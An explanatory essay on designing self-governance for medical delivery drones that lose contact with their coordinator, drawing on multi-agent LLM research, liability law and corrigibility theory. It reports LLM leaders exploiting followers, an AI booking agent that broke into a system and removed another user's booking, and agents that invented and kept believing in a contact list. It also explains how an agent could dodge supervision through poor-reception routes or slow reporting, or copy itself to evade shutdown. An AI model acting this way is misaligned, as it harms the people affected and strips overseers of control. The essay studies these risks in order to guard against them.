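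Zone A's decisions about its own clinics should stand after the coordinator returns, even if the coordinator would have chosen differently. The zone has standing authority over them, and reversing them would waste battery and confuse the clinics. The operator can still review them and change the rules for the next outage. A fair review requires a record of what each drone did and what it knew at the time. After the Überlingen collision, the BFU similarly recommended recording the sound at controllers' workstations and sending TCAS advisories to controllers automatically. After its outage, AWS disabled the responsible program worldwide until it could fix the fault, and began building tests of the recovery process.

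## How language-model agents behave when they govern themselves

Raft works because every drone's software follows the same rules for voting and stepping down. Language-model agents have to interpret their instructions, so they may apply a rule differently each time or find a reason to ignore it. Since 2024, researchers have put groups of these agents in charge of simulated fisheries, shared funds and defence teams. The agents can organise themselves, but leaders often take advantage of their followers, and groups without a leader often fail to agree. Some of the best results came from teams in which ordinary software settled conflicts.

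### When followers can restrain a leader

In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) studied agents that can join a group, leave it or offer to lead one. Joining saves money because members split a fixed fee, but it also lets the leader take money from them. A follower's only defence is to leave, which raises everyone else's share of the fee, including the leader's.

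The simulations used these values:

- Each group pays a fee of 1 per round, split equally. An agent on its own pays the whole fee.
- Each follower also bears a cost of 0.6 per round for giving up control.
- The leader can take 0.4 per round from each follower it chooses to exploit.
- Members stay for five rounds at a time, and exploited followers must then leave.
- After each round, the game has a 99% chance of continuing.

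Joining a group is worthwhile only if the group has at least three members, including the leader. In a group of m members, a follower spends 1/m + 0.6 per round, while an agent alone spends 1, so 1/m must be no more than 0.4.

There is also a maximum size at which the threat of leaving still restrains the leader. Exploiting one follower for five rounds earns the leader about 1.96 on average, slightly less than 5 × 0.4 because the game may end early. If that follower then leaves, the leader's share of the fee rises from 1/m to 1/(m − 1), an increase of 1/(m(m − 1)) per round. The leader can expect to pay this for about 95.1 further rounds (0.99⁵ ÷ 0.01), so holding back is worthwhile only if:

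95.1 ÷ (m(m − 1)) ≥ 1.96

| Group size | Leader's gain from exploiting one follower | Leader's later loss if that follower leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.96 | 15.85 |
| 7 | 1.96 | 2.26 |
| 8 | 1.96 | 1.70 |

In a group of eight, each follower affects the leader's costs so little that the leader gains by exploiting them. A workable group therefore has three to seven members, and 30 agents would need between five and ten leaders. Under these assumptions, a single leader for everyone cannot be held in check, so Mukhopadhyay and colleagues conclude that accountable leadership has to be polycentric.

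The range depends heavily on the chosen values. If exploited followers left only half the time, the upper limit would fall to five, and if members had to stay for 20 rounds, it would fall to three. If followers could never leave, no group could restrain its leader this way. This is a problem for a fleet because a flood that cuts zone A off from the coordinator may also prevent its drones from joining another zone's leader. Strict limits on a leader's powers would still protect those drones.

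Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations, each with 30 agents that used GPT-6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model. Each simulation lasted 20 epochs of five rounds. In five simulations, one randomly chosen agent began as the leader of all 30. In the other five, every agent began alone and could volunteer to lead. At least two groups of three to seven members coexisted in 117 of the 200 epochs.

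| Outcome | One leader at the start | No leader at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs with several groups of workable size | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Share of followers' rounds with exploitation, after the first epoch | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the savings from forming groups | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means the followers as a whole did worse than if each had stayed alone. This happened in four of the five simulations that began with one leader. The decentralised start led to less exploitation, but five pairs of simulations are too few to measure the difference precisely.

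No simulation kept several workable groups throughout. Groups grew to as many as 14 members, their leaders exploited them, and followers left and joined other groups. Followers' departures deterred leaders less than the formula assumes, because leaders could recruit replacements and former followers could return. Some leaders explicitly counted on this when they decided to exploit their followers.

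The researchers also gave GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, 1,988 of the decisions that Luna leaders had faced. Sol began exploiting at least one more follower in 41.8% of them, compared with 31.8% for Luna. In groups of more than seven, the rates were 44% for Sol and 28% for Luna. Both models had volunteered to lead more than 96% of the time, so their willingness to lead did not indicate how they would treat their followers.

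When only Sol chose to exploit, Luna mostly discussed the higher fees that would follow in its explanations, while Sol mostly discussed finding replacements. These explanations may not reveal what caused the decisions. Sol also never led a group of its own, so the comparison doesn't show what a society of Sol agents would do.

The experiment has two larger limits as evidence about fleets. First, the instructions told each agent to maximise its own payoff, and the payoffs rewarded exploitation. Agents that serve one operator should have less reason to exploit each other, though a leader rewarded for its own deliveries might still keep the best corridor slots. Second, no leader crashed or lost contact, so the simulations show how leaders may use their authority but not how well a group replaces a leader that disappears.

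### Sharing a fishery

Much of the research on how language-model agents share a resource builds on GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the fishing version, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, the agents decide at the same time how much to catch, then talk, and repeat this for up to 12 simulated months. The remaining fish reproduce, and the game ends early if the stock collapses. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), only a small fraction of the models in the original study kept their resource from collapsing. Most failures came from poor reasoning about the long-term effects of taking too much.

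In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents write their own laws for the fishery. An agent writes a law as a short program, other software tests it, and the group passes it by majority vote. Approved laws run automatically in every later round, so catch limits are binding. This gives the agents what Elinor Ostrom called the right to manage.

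Each agent needs seven fish a round, or 35 for the group. An agent that runs short and has no savings starves. The stock left after fishing doubles, up to the lake's capacity, so a lake that holds 100 fish can supply 50 a round indefinitely. In two harder versions, the lake shrinks during the game.

| Lake's final capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Success without laws | Success with the agents' own laws |
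|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| 65 | 32.5 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 56 | 28 | 0% | 2.5% |

A run counts as a success if the group lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group expelled members. Each figure comes from 40 runs, five for each of eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. In the full lake, at least one agent lasted to the end in 72.5% of runs even without laws. This suggests that newer models conserve fish better than most of those in the 2024 study, but the two games have different rules. Rehm also didn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

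The benefit of self-government in the full lake is uncertain. The difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.035), but not after Rehm corrected for the six comparisons in the study (p = 0.21).

In the smallest lake, the sustainable catch could support four agents (4 × 7 = 28) but not five. The agents often proposed expelling someone but seldom agreed to do it. Across all three lakes, 16.9% of proposals had a preview that named agents to be expelled, and only 1.6% of those proposals passed.

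The way the ballot presented an expulsion had a large effect on how agents voted. Rehm took one law from an earlier game and asked agents to vote on slightly different versions. When the preview named the agent that would have to leave immediately, 8.3% of votes were in favour, compared with 54.7% when the expulsion would happen later and the preview showed no effects. Most voters in the second case still mentioned the expulsion in their reasons, so they had generally understood the law.

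A single sentence in the instructions could change the vote even more. In a separate test, set in the smallest lake, agents voted for their own removal 91% of the time after a note about duty to the community and 2.5% of the time after a note about self-interest. If an operator let drones vote on which clinics go without medicine, a small change in wording might change the result. It would be safer to decide the order of priority before the flood.

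Rehm tested three changes with the smallest lake. Giving the group 100 fish in savings raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the 40 runs kept all five members. The agents still had to pass a law before using the savings. Letting the models reason for longer also raised the success rate to 27.5%, but every successful group had expelled a member. When one agent could pass laws without a vote, the success rate was 15%, which was not clearly better than under majority rule. For a fleet, a reserve has the advantage of not requiring the agents to choose a member to expel.

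### Monitoring and penalties in software

Researchers began turning Ostrom's principles into software long before today's language models. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis (2012) expressed six of the eight as executable rules in a formal logic. Their program tracks each agent's powers, permissions and duties, and updates them after every event. In their simulations, the principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members.

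Graduated penalties for the drones could work in a similar way:

1. The hatch at the depot records how many doses each drone takes, and the other drones in its zone can read the record.
2. The first time a drone takes too many, the hatch sends a warning to it and to its neighbours.
3. After a second offence, the drone needs a neighbour's approval for each collection.
4. After a third, the hatch stops serving the drone until staff have inspected it.
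5. If the hatch miscounted, two other drones can cancel the penalty.

The last step follows Ostrom's principle on settling disputes. The neighbours can monitor one another because they have access to the record, and the drones need no central coordinator as long as the hatch works.

Pitt and colleagues' agents were ordinary programs, so their results can't show whether penalties would deter a language model. In theory, penalties encourage cooperation by making selfish choices less rewarding. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses Ostrom's principles as mechanisms that change the payoffs of the games agents play. But the changed payoffs can affect an agent's behaviour only if the agent takes them into account.

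*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) cites human experiments in which players sustained cooperation by punishing one another, and others in which people chose to join groups that allowed punishment.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tested language-model agents in a similar game. Four players each decide how much to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. After seeing the contributions, players can pay to punish one another. This option did not increase cooperation at any model size tested. Agents that contributed more also tended to receive more punishment, which discourages the cooperation that punishment is meant to protect.

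The size of the penalty and who sets it may matter too. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents reliably identified and punished uncooperative members. But when the researchers let the model choose the size of the penalty, uncooperative agents took over the population by the second round of the simulation. Higher penalties set by the researchers moved the agents to cooperative strategies.

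Whether longer reasoning helps agents govern themselves seems to depend on the game. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents chose each round between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that did not. Reasoning models tended to free-ride, benefiting from the shared pot without contributing their share. In Rehm's smallest lake, longer reasoning helped.

These experiments give little support for small first penalties. Ostrom's farmers learned from a modest fine that their neighbours were watching. But a language-model agent may start its next job with no memory of the fine, and losing points may not affect anything it was trained to pursue. Preventing violations, such as by having the hatch enforce each zone's quota, is more dependable because it works however the agent reacts to penalties.

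Monitoring can still help find and correct mistakes, as it did in the *MeshHeal* experiment, where the benefit did not depend on the threat of a penalty.

### Agreement without a leader

Without a leader, language-model agents may have to reach agreement by talking. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could settle on one whole number from 0 to 50, with nothing at stake. The agents exchanged proposals and reasons for up to 50 rounds, or until two-thirds of them voted to stop. A run succeeded if they all held the same number at the end and one of them had started with it.

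With no malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Most failures were stalemates, which are safer than two conflicting decisions but would leave drones hovering. Warning the agents that some of them might be malicious reduced the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though every agent was honest.

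Berdoz and colleagues tested two small models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The larger one succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%, so today's strongest models may do much better. The results are still a reason to test a model before relying on it for this task.

Ordinary software can make even a weak model more reliable. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) used a filter from older research on unreliable computers. It removes the highest and lowest proposals before each agent makes its next one. Suppose six drones need a common waiting altitude and propose 40, 55, 60, 60, 65 and 120 metres. If at most one drone is faulty, the filter removes 40 and 120. A faulty drone then can't pull the others far from the altitudes they prefer.

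Anand and Pappas tested 15 honest agents that used a small Llama model, and added saboteurs instructed to prevent agreement. With two saboteurs, the honest agents agreed in one of ten trials without the filter and in all ten with it. In another test with no saboteurs, the filter raised successful trials from six of ten to all ten.

The saboteurs in these tests proposed extreme values and didn't know about the filter. A saboteur that proposed values near the middle could have passed the filter. The method also works only for answers that lie on a scale, so it can't decide which of two drones should enter the corridor first.

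Some models can resolve simple conflicts without discussion. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), teams of agents divided up goals and ran into 8,511 conflicts, most of them between two agents. With five of the seven models, the agents agreed on more than 90% of conflicts in the first round, and with the best model they agreed on 99%. With every model, teams finished the work faster than they did under a rule that always favoured the lowest-numbered agent. But with two of the models, both Llama, they were still slower than a simple program with no language model.

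This ability could help drones divide up roads to search, because a failure to agree would only delay the search. In the corridor, the drones should keep to the timetable instead, because even a 1% failure rate could mean a collision.

Agents can also coordinate through shared notes, but models differ greatly in whether they do. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) tested agents that could coordinate through a shared memory but had no instruction to do so. GPT-6 Astra agents coordinated in all 50 simulated worlds, compared with 2 of 50 for Claude Sonnet 5 and none of 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model than Sonnet 5, coordinated in all 40 of its valid worlds. An operator that relied on unprompted coordination could lose it by switching to a more capable model, so it should give agents a written instruction to coordinate and test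 that instruction again after each upgrade.

### Team structure and faulty messages

The arrangement of a team affects how well it copes with bad links. Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh (2026), in *Consensus Within, Competition Between*, simulated four defenders that had to keep intruders out of an area for 40 seconds. They compared three ways to assign the work:

| Type of team | How it assigns tasks | Runs in which an intruder got in |
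|---|---|---|
| Commander | One agent gives orders to all four | 32% |
| Independent | Each agent picks its own task | 29% |
| Auction | Agents bid, and software gives each task to one bidder | 15% |

In the auction, each defender's program scores the tasks it could take. The language model may adjust those scores only by choosing from options the researchers wrote beforehand. The defenders then exchange bids until no two hold the same task. Independent agents used the same scores but skipped the exchange, so two could chase one intruder while another intruder got through.

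These figures cover four network conditions, including lost messages and short radio range. Short range raised the commander's failure rate by 18 percentage points compared with a perfect network, although the true increase could be anywhere from 1 to 36 points. In a separate condition, one defender's false reports raised it by 12 points. The auction team's rate never changed by more than five points. But both the software and the model mattered. When a low-cost model got more control over the bids, intruders got past the auction team 38 percentage points more often.

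The independent agents did about as well as the commander, which may be the most useful result for a fleet that loses its coordinator. But the game was very simple, and it paused while the models worked out their answers. None of the network conditions removed the commander, so the experiment shows how teams handle poor links, not how they recover when the commander crashes.

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately dropped, delayed or damaged messages in more than 29,000 runs of language-model teams. Flat teams completed 53% of tasks despite these faults, compared with about 3% for teams that passed work down a line or through a hierarchy. This is only limited evidence against hierarchy, because almost all of the difference came from faults at one stage, when an agent sends evidence to whoever makes the final decision. In flat teams, the evidence could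 still arrive by another route. When the faults affected earlier instructions or results, the three types of team differed by less than one percentage point.

Having a second route for important information seems to matter more than having no leader. The extra links no longer helped when the same fault affected every route. Switching to a flat team fixed 19% to 27% of the runs that had failed under another arrangement, while switching models fixed less than 5%.

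Incomplete messages were especially hard to notice, and 76.2% of the failures they caused gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. If a drone receives "take ten doses to clinic 4" without the instruction to keep them cold, the order still looks complete. The software can guard against this by rejecting any order that doesn't include a temperature.

Other studies also find that structure matters, although they differ on how much. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) found that a team's structure affected information loss about as much as the choice of model did. Facts often disappeared when an agent merged reports from several branches into one. In *ResMAS* (2026), teams generally became more resilient as they gained members and links, and a hierarchy coped better than a team with one central agent. Both results favour a fleet with zone leaders and some direct links between zones over one that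 routes every message through the coordinator.

### Orchestrators as a source of failure

Developers of language-model teams often call the coordinator an orchestrator. It divides a job into parts, gives them to worker agents called executors, and combines the results. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failures in four such systems, which did research, wrote software, browsed the web or answered questions from documents. People read the records and attributed each failure to either the orchestrator's planning or an executor's use of tools. On average, they attributed 67.7% of the failures to orchestrators, with a high of 79% in the system that answered questions from documents.

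This figure overstates how often an orchestrator makes the first mistake. When an executor fails, the orchestrator may try to work around the problem, and can be blamed if that attempt fails. The figure also depends on human judgements about which agent was at fault, and all four orchestrators used GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

Zhu and colleagues then tested more than 20 models as orchestrators on 679 tasks. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 44% of them, and GPT-5 completed 12%. When the researchers reduced GPT-5's reasoning effort, the share of steps it chose correctly rose from 25% to 30%. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning crowds out the workers' reports. The orchestrators were 2025 models directing older ones, and the researchers generated the tasks with an automated process they designed. The results may therefore be weak evidence about today's best orchestrators, but they show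 that a model's strength on individual problems poorly predicts how well it coordinates others.

Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted faults themselves, so they knew where each failure began. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of calculations in which each step used the previous result. The researchers tried five kinds of fault, 30 times each:

| Fault | Runs with a correct final answer |
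|---|---|
| A tool stops working | 100% |
| An instruction is ambiguous | 30% |
| Earlier information is wrong | 0% |
| Two agents report different results | 0% |
| An agent acts too early | 0% |

When the calculator failed, the model did the sum itself. When the information it received was wrong, it had no way to work around the problem, and each error spread to every later step. Retrying didn't help because the wrong information was still there. The pattern was similar when the researchers presented the calculations as a loan application, although the model then recovered from only 70% of the tool failures.

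The zeros come partly from the study's design, because a wrong number early in a chain of sums makes the final answer wrong unless the error is caught. Real jobs may offer more chances to notice an error. Chen and colleagues also chose how often each fault occurred, so their study shows how failures spread but not how often orchestrators cause them in practice.

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared failures across team structures and found that in centralised teams, the standard the central agent uses to check work gradually drifts from what its workers are doing. Replacing a faulty leader may take several attempts, because the next one could be faulty too. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) therefore proposes that agents evaluate everyone's answers at once instead of voting on one leader's answer at a time.

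Like a captured coordinator, an orchestrator that makes these mistakes keeps sending orders, and asking it to repeat one won't reveal the error. A drone therefore needs information that doesn't pass through the orchestrator. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a model with a routing role seemed to contain errors better when it could repair the chain from a trusted record, but most of the gain came from the record itself. To check how many doses remain, the drones could use the hatch's own count.

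## Where the comparison with human emergency response breaks

The argument for organising a fleet like a good emergency service is that drones that lose their coordinator should do well with the kind of freedom Coast Guard crews had after Katrina. Acting on their own initiative, those crews rescued people whom a distant headquarters could not have directed them to. *Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2017) also credits separate units with the strengths Behnke describes, such as varied solutions and redundancy.

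Applying this to a fleet requires six assumptions:

1. Local units know more than the centre.
2. They have authority of their own.
3. They don't all fail for the same reason.
4. They helped make the rules and live with the results.
5. Other people welcome their initiative.
6. None of them wants to lose contact.

All six are at least roughly true of a good emergency service, but for a fleet, some are false and others are true of only part of its work.

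### What a drone knows that its coordinator doesn't

A drone above clinic 4 can see that the landing pad is under water, which the coordinator may not learn for several minutes, so the drone is better placed to decide whether to land. But it can't see that a hospital in zone C is about to evacuate and will need most of the medicine. Morrison and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in adapting to climate change, where an action that helps one place may harm others downstream or much further away.

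People on the scene often know a district from years of working there, like the wildlife officers who described parts of New Orleans to the search teams. A drone that arrived from another depot yesterday has the same map and software as the other eleven, so its position is its only connection to the district.

An operator can partly make up for this by giving every drone a copy of the coordinator's data on the wider situation and letting the drones pool their observations. The copy stays useful for facts that change slowly, such as where the hospitals are, but not for facts that change quickly, such as how many patients each hospital has.

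Pooling can also spread mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, describes an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which language-model agents share a digital workspace. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts for an event and told another to look it up. The second agent created an empty file with a suitable name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them there wasn't one. Drones could reduce this risk by marking each shared record as something a drone saw, worked out or heard from another drone.

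### Who answers for a decision made alone

A drone has only the authority its operator gives it, whereas the Coast Guard's right to rescue people comes from the law. In most countries, an AI agent can't own property, make contracts in its own right or bear liability, as Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* explains. Liability for harm a drone causes while out of contact therefore has to fall on a person or company.

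Under a California law that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. A fleet operator would probably struggle to argue that it couldn't foresee its drones acting alone, since it wrote the rules for that situation.

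If a drone hits a power line during an outage because its language model misread a map, the model's developer, the company that installed it and the operator that set the fallback rules may all share the blame. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that even if autonomy is no excuse, not every harm is the act of a single party. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, proposes three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems.

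It is also unclear how careful an operator must be. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a central dispute over whether companies should pay for any harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. Under the second rule, a court would have to decide whether the operator had prepared sensibly for an outage. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers another basis for liability. Employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work, and courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents.

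Transport law is moving responsibility towards the operator. A proposed US rule for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight would shift the burden of compliance from pilots to the companies that run the flights, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA sent the final version for White House review on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). In the UK, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the person in charge of a self-driving car, under certain conditions, from prosecution for the way the car drives, though this protection did not take effect when the Act passed.

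Even so, drones can make decisions alone. A company can be held responsible for a choice that its coordinator cannot overrule, just as an airline is responsible for a pilot's choices in flight. Liability rules may, however, affect how cautious the drones are. A collision has an obvious victim and cause, whereas a patient whose medicine never arrived would have to show that the drone's waiting caused the harm. An operator worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore make its drones wait too long.

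Establishing responsibility also requires good records. Srinivasan (2026) wants policymakers to act before courts have to improvise, by requiring systems that trace an agent's actions. But Reid and colleagues point out that some harms have no decisive step. If four drones swap clinics several times, each swap may be reasonable and the insulin may still arrive too late. They suggest assigning accountability to particular roles beforehand, so it doesn't depend on finding one agent at fault.

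### Copies that fail together

Spare units help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the twelve drones has a 5% chance of breaking down on any night. If the breakdowns are independent, six or more drones will fail on the same night about once in 90,000 nights, leaving too few for the seven-drone majority needed to elect a leader. But if the cause is a software fault that a storm triggers in every drone at once, the fleet will lose its majority on one night in 20.

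Language models have a less obvious version of this problem, because even models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined answers from two public rankings of models. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the wrong answers matched:

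| Ranking | Number of models | Same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made the same errors more often. More accurate models did too, even those from different companies, so upgrading a mixed fleet could make its errors more alike. People share misconceptions too, but Kim and colleagues cite a study of creative tasks in which models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did.

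Later studies found similar patterns. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found confident errors that GPT-4.1 shared with Claude models, but compared them on only 46 questions. The paper adds that flawed questions might explain some of the shared errors, and this could be true of the other studies too.

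A vote can't help when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models based on how often pairs failed together predicted that all would fail on only about 2.3%. With so few failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%, but the comparison suggests that testing models in pairs can make a large mixed group look safer than it is.

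Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined whether it helps to choose a checker from a different model family. Suppose two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no correlation. They will both accept a false claim at this rate:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Across 15 models, the correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims, choosing them from different families would reduce the share of false claims that both accept from 4.2% to 3.3%. Keeping both checkers in one family but lowering their individual error rates from 10% to 8% would reduce it just as much.

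The measured benefit of pairing models from different families was small and inconsistent. Gorbett and colleagues used two methods to read the models' judgements from their internal activity. With one method, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With the other, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%, respectively.

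Mixing models still has some value. In Chen's tests, a varied group did better than repeated answers from one model when quality was similar, although combining models rarely beat the best one alone. An operator choosing a second model to check the first should care more about its accuracy than about who made it. A check that doesn't use a language model, such as the hatch's count of doses, may be better still because it isn't subject to a language model's misconceptions. All these studies tested answers to questions, not flying. The drones' collision rules should be identical in any case, or the fleet could repeat the conflict over Überlingen.

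### Rules without consent or a stake

The farmers Elinor Ostrom studied helped write the rules for sharing water, and their own crops suffered if the rules were bad. Helping to write the rules let them use what they knew about the land and gave them a reason to regard the rules as fair. A drone needs no such reason to accept its quota, because its software enforces the limit.

But a drone also can't be fired or sued, and Reid and colleagues note that these threats don't deter AI agents, whose identities may be short-lived. The drone's operator can lose money, but its losses may not match the harm to patients. If its contract sets the same penalty for every missed dose, the cheapest plan may be to skip the most remote clinic, even if the sickest patients are there.

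The lack of a personal stake has one advantage. Ostrom's farmers needed monitors because each had a field that would benefit from stolen water. A drone gains nothing from an extra dose unless its designers reward it for deliveries. If they do, it may behave more like the leaders in *The Delegation Dilemma*, who took money from their followers.

The patients and staff at the clinics live with the drones' decisions, so they are the ones whose consent matters. Before the flood, the clinics could agree on each zone's quota and on which patients should come first. An operator that wrote the rules alone might favour its best customers. Morrison and colleagues cite research on an Indonesian forest-protection programme that many people regard as polycentric, but in which powerful organisations shaped the arrangements to suit themselves. So inviting every clinic to a meeting won't be enough if the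 largest hospital controls what they decide.

### When initiative becomes a fault

The C-130 pilot who gave up her inspection to relay radio messages was a success story for the Coast Guard, but people react differently when an AI agent widens its own task. Axios reports that an Australian user wanted a place in a full fitness class, and the user's AI agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone who had already booked.

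The two cases differ in what was done as well as who did it. The pilot used a plane she already had and put off an inspection, while the booking agent took another person's place and broke through a safeguard. A pilot who seized another crew's fuel would also have received little praise. This suggests judging people and machines by the same standard, and allowing drones any initiative that would be acceptable from a pilot.

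There are still reasons to be stricter with machines. The pilot's decision changed only one mission, but twelve drones with the same software might all decide to relay messages, leaving none to deliver the medicine. The pilot's commanders could also rely on years of shared training to predict what she would consider reasonable. Reid and colleagues warn that a language-model agent, while working, may interpret an instruction differently from how the person meant it.

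Reid and colleagues add that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose agent might do, so risk assessors often refuse to approve such systems. Developers usually respond by restricting the agent's actions until an ordinary assessment can cover them, which also limits the agent to more routine work.

An agent that never improvises can do serious harm. Suppose rescue crews in a flood lose their radio link while a drone that could relay their messages sits on a nearby roof. If relaying isn't one of its assigned tasks, the drone will stay there while people drown. Investigators may never notice this failure, because the drone's log will contain no rule violations.

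As a compromise, the operator could approve some alternative tasks beforehand. For example, it could let a drone relay messages if it has no delivery waiting, no other drone in its zone is already relaying, and it keeps to its quota and corridor slot. The four drones in the zone would have to agree on which one relays, or follow a fixed order. This would allow the C-130 pilot's choice, but only because somebody has already thought of it, and the approved tasks would not cover a new problem.

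Reid and colleagues also suggest that people could approve an agent's plans instead of trying to assess everything it might do, or treat the agent more like an apprentice and judge it on its record. Approving plans requires contact, so it can't help a drone that is already cut off. A good record from earlier work could help, because the operator could add tasks to the list as the drones' suggestions proved sound. Even then, as Reid and colleagues note, an AI agent can't be accountable in the way an apprentice can.

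### Agents that gain from losing contact

A Coast Guard crew that loses its radio normally wants to get it back, but an AI agent may not want to restore contact. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues explained that an agent pursuing a goal usually has a reason to resist correction, because people who change its goal or switch it off will prevent it from achieving its current goal. A corrigible agent would cooperate with correction. It would also repair a broken safety mechanism, such as a drone's link to its coordinator, or at least tell people about the fault.

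One proposal is to make an agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its off switch, so that it has no reason to prevent this. But a completely indifferent agent would also have no reason to keep the switch working. A drone designed this way wouldn't cut its own link, but it might not restore a lost one.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, takes a different approach. An agent that wants what its operator wants, but is unsure what that is, has a reason to value a supervisor who can stop it. Suppose a drone is considering an unusual flight, with an 80% chance of bringing the operator a benefit of 10 and a 20% chance of causing a harm of 20. Flying without asking is worth 4 on average:

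0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

A supervisor who could always tell which case applied would stop the harmful flights and allow the rest, so asking would be worth 8. That is 4 more than flying alone, so the link is worth 4 to the drone. A drone that was certain the flight was good would see no benefit in asking, even if it was mistaken. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer in a fraction e of cases, asking is worth 8 − 12e, which is less than flying alone once e exceeds one-third.

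All of this depends on the drone's goals matching the operator's. If training has rewarded it only for the number of deliveries, it has an incentive to avoid supervision, because a supervisor can stop its flights. It could do so simply by choosing routes with poor reception or by being slow to report that the link had returned, and both would look like bad luck. A simple autopilot can't reason this way, but a capable language-model agent might. This argument explains how the incentive could arise but doesn't establish how often real agents would act on it.

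The system should be designed so that an agent gains nothing from isolation, whatever its aims. An agent should never have more powers out of contact than in contact, the same rule that stops an attacker from gaining by jamming the link. This is necessary but not sufficient, because a working coordinator can also veto a flight that a drone normally has permission to make, and a drone that loses contact escapes that veto. Any permission that depends on supervision therefore has to expire after a short time, so that losing contact ends the permission just as a refusal would.

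Something outside the agent must also enforce the limits, since an agent trying to escape supervision may ignore its own rules. The hatch can withhold extra doses whatever reason the drone gives for requesting them. The operator can compare how often drones lose contact on the same routes and inspect any that lose it unusually often.

Helper agents need time limits too, as in OpenAI's scheme. Reid and colleagues also recommend passing any shutdown order down the chain, although the order may not arrive during a partition. In the most extreme case they discuss, an agent copies itself, obtains its own computing power and evades shutdown. They suggest protections such as capping spending and the number of copies, and using models that aren't capable enough to do this.

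These precautions also restrict agents that share their operator's aims. A loyal drone will sometimes stop when its permission expires, even though continuing would have been best for the clinic. The operator has to accept this loss as long as it can't reliably tell loyal agents from disloyal ones.

### Where fleets do better than people

Before take-off, the operator can confirm that all twelve drones have the same version of every rule, and ground any that don't. The Coast Guard could train its crews to common standards, but it couldn't check that 4,000 people remembered them exactly the same way.

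A fleet can also keep much better records than human responders can. Accounts of the Coast Guard's work after Katrina relied heavily on interviews with its own officials. Drones can log every message, decision and movement. Reid and colleagues recommend also recording what each agent inferred from a message, so that investigators can find where a misunderstanding began. Records of inferences are less reliable for language models, because a model's written reasoning may not match how it reached a decision.

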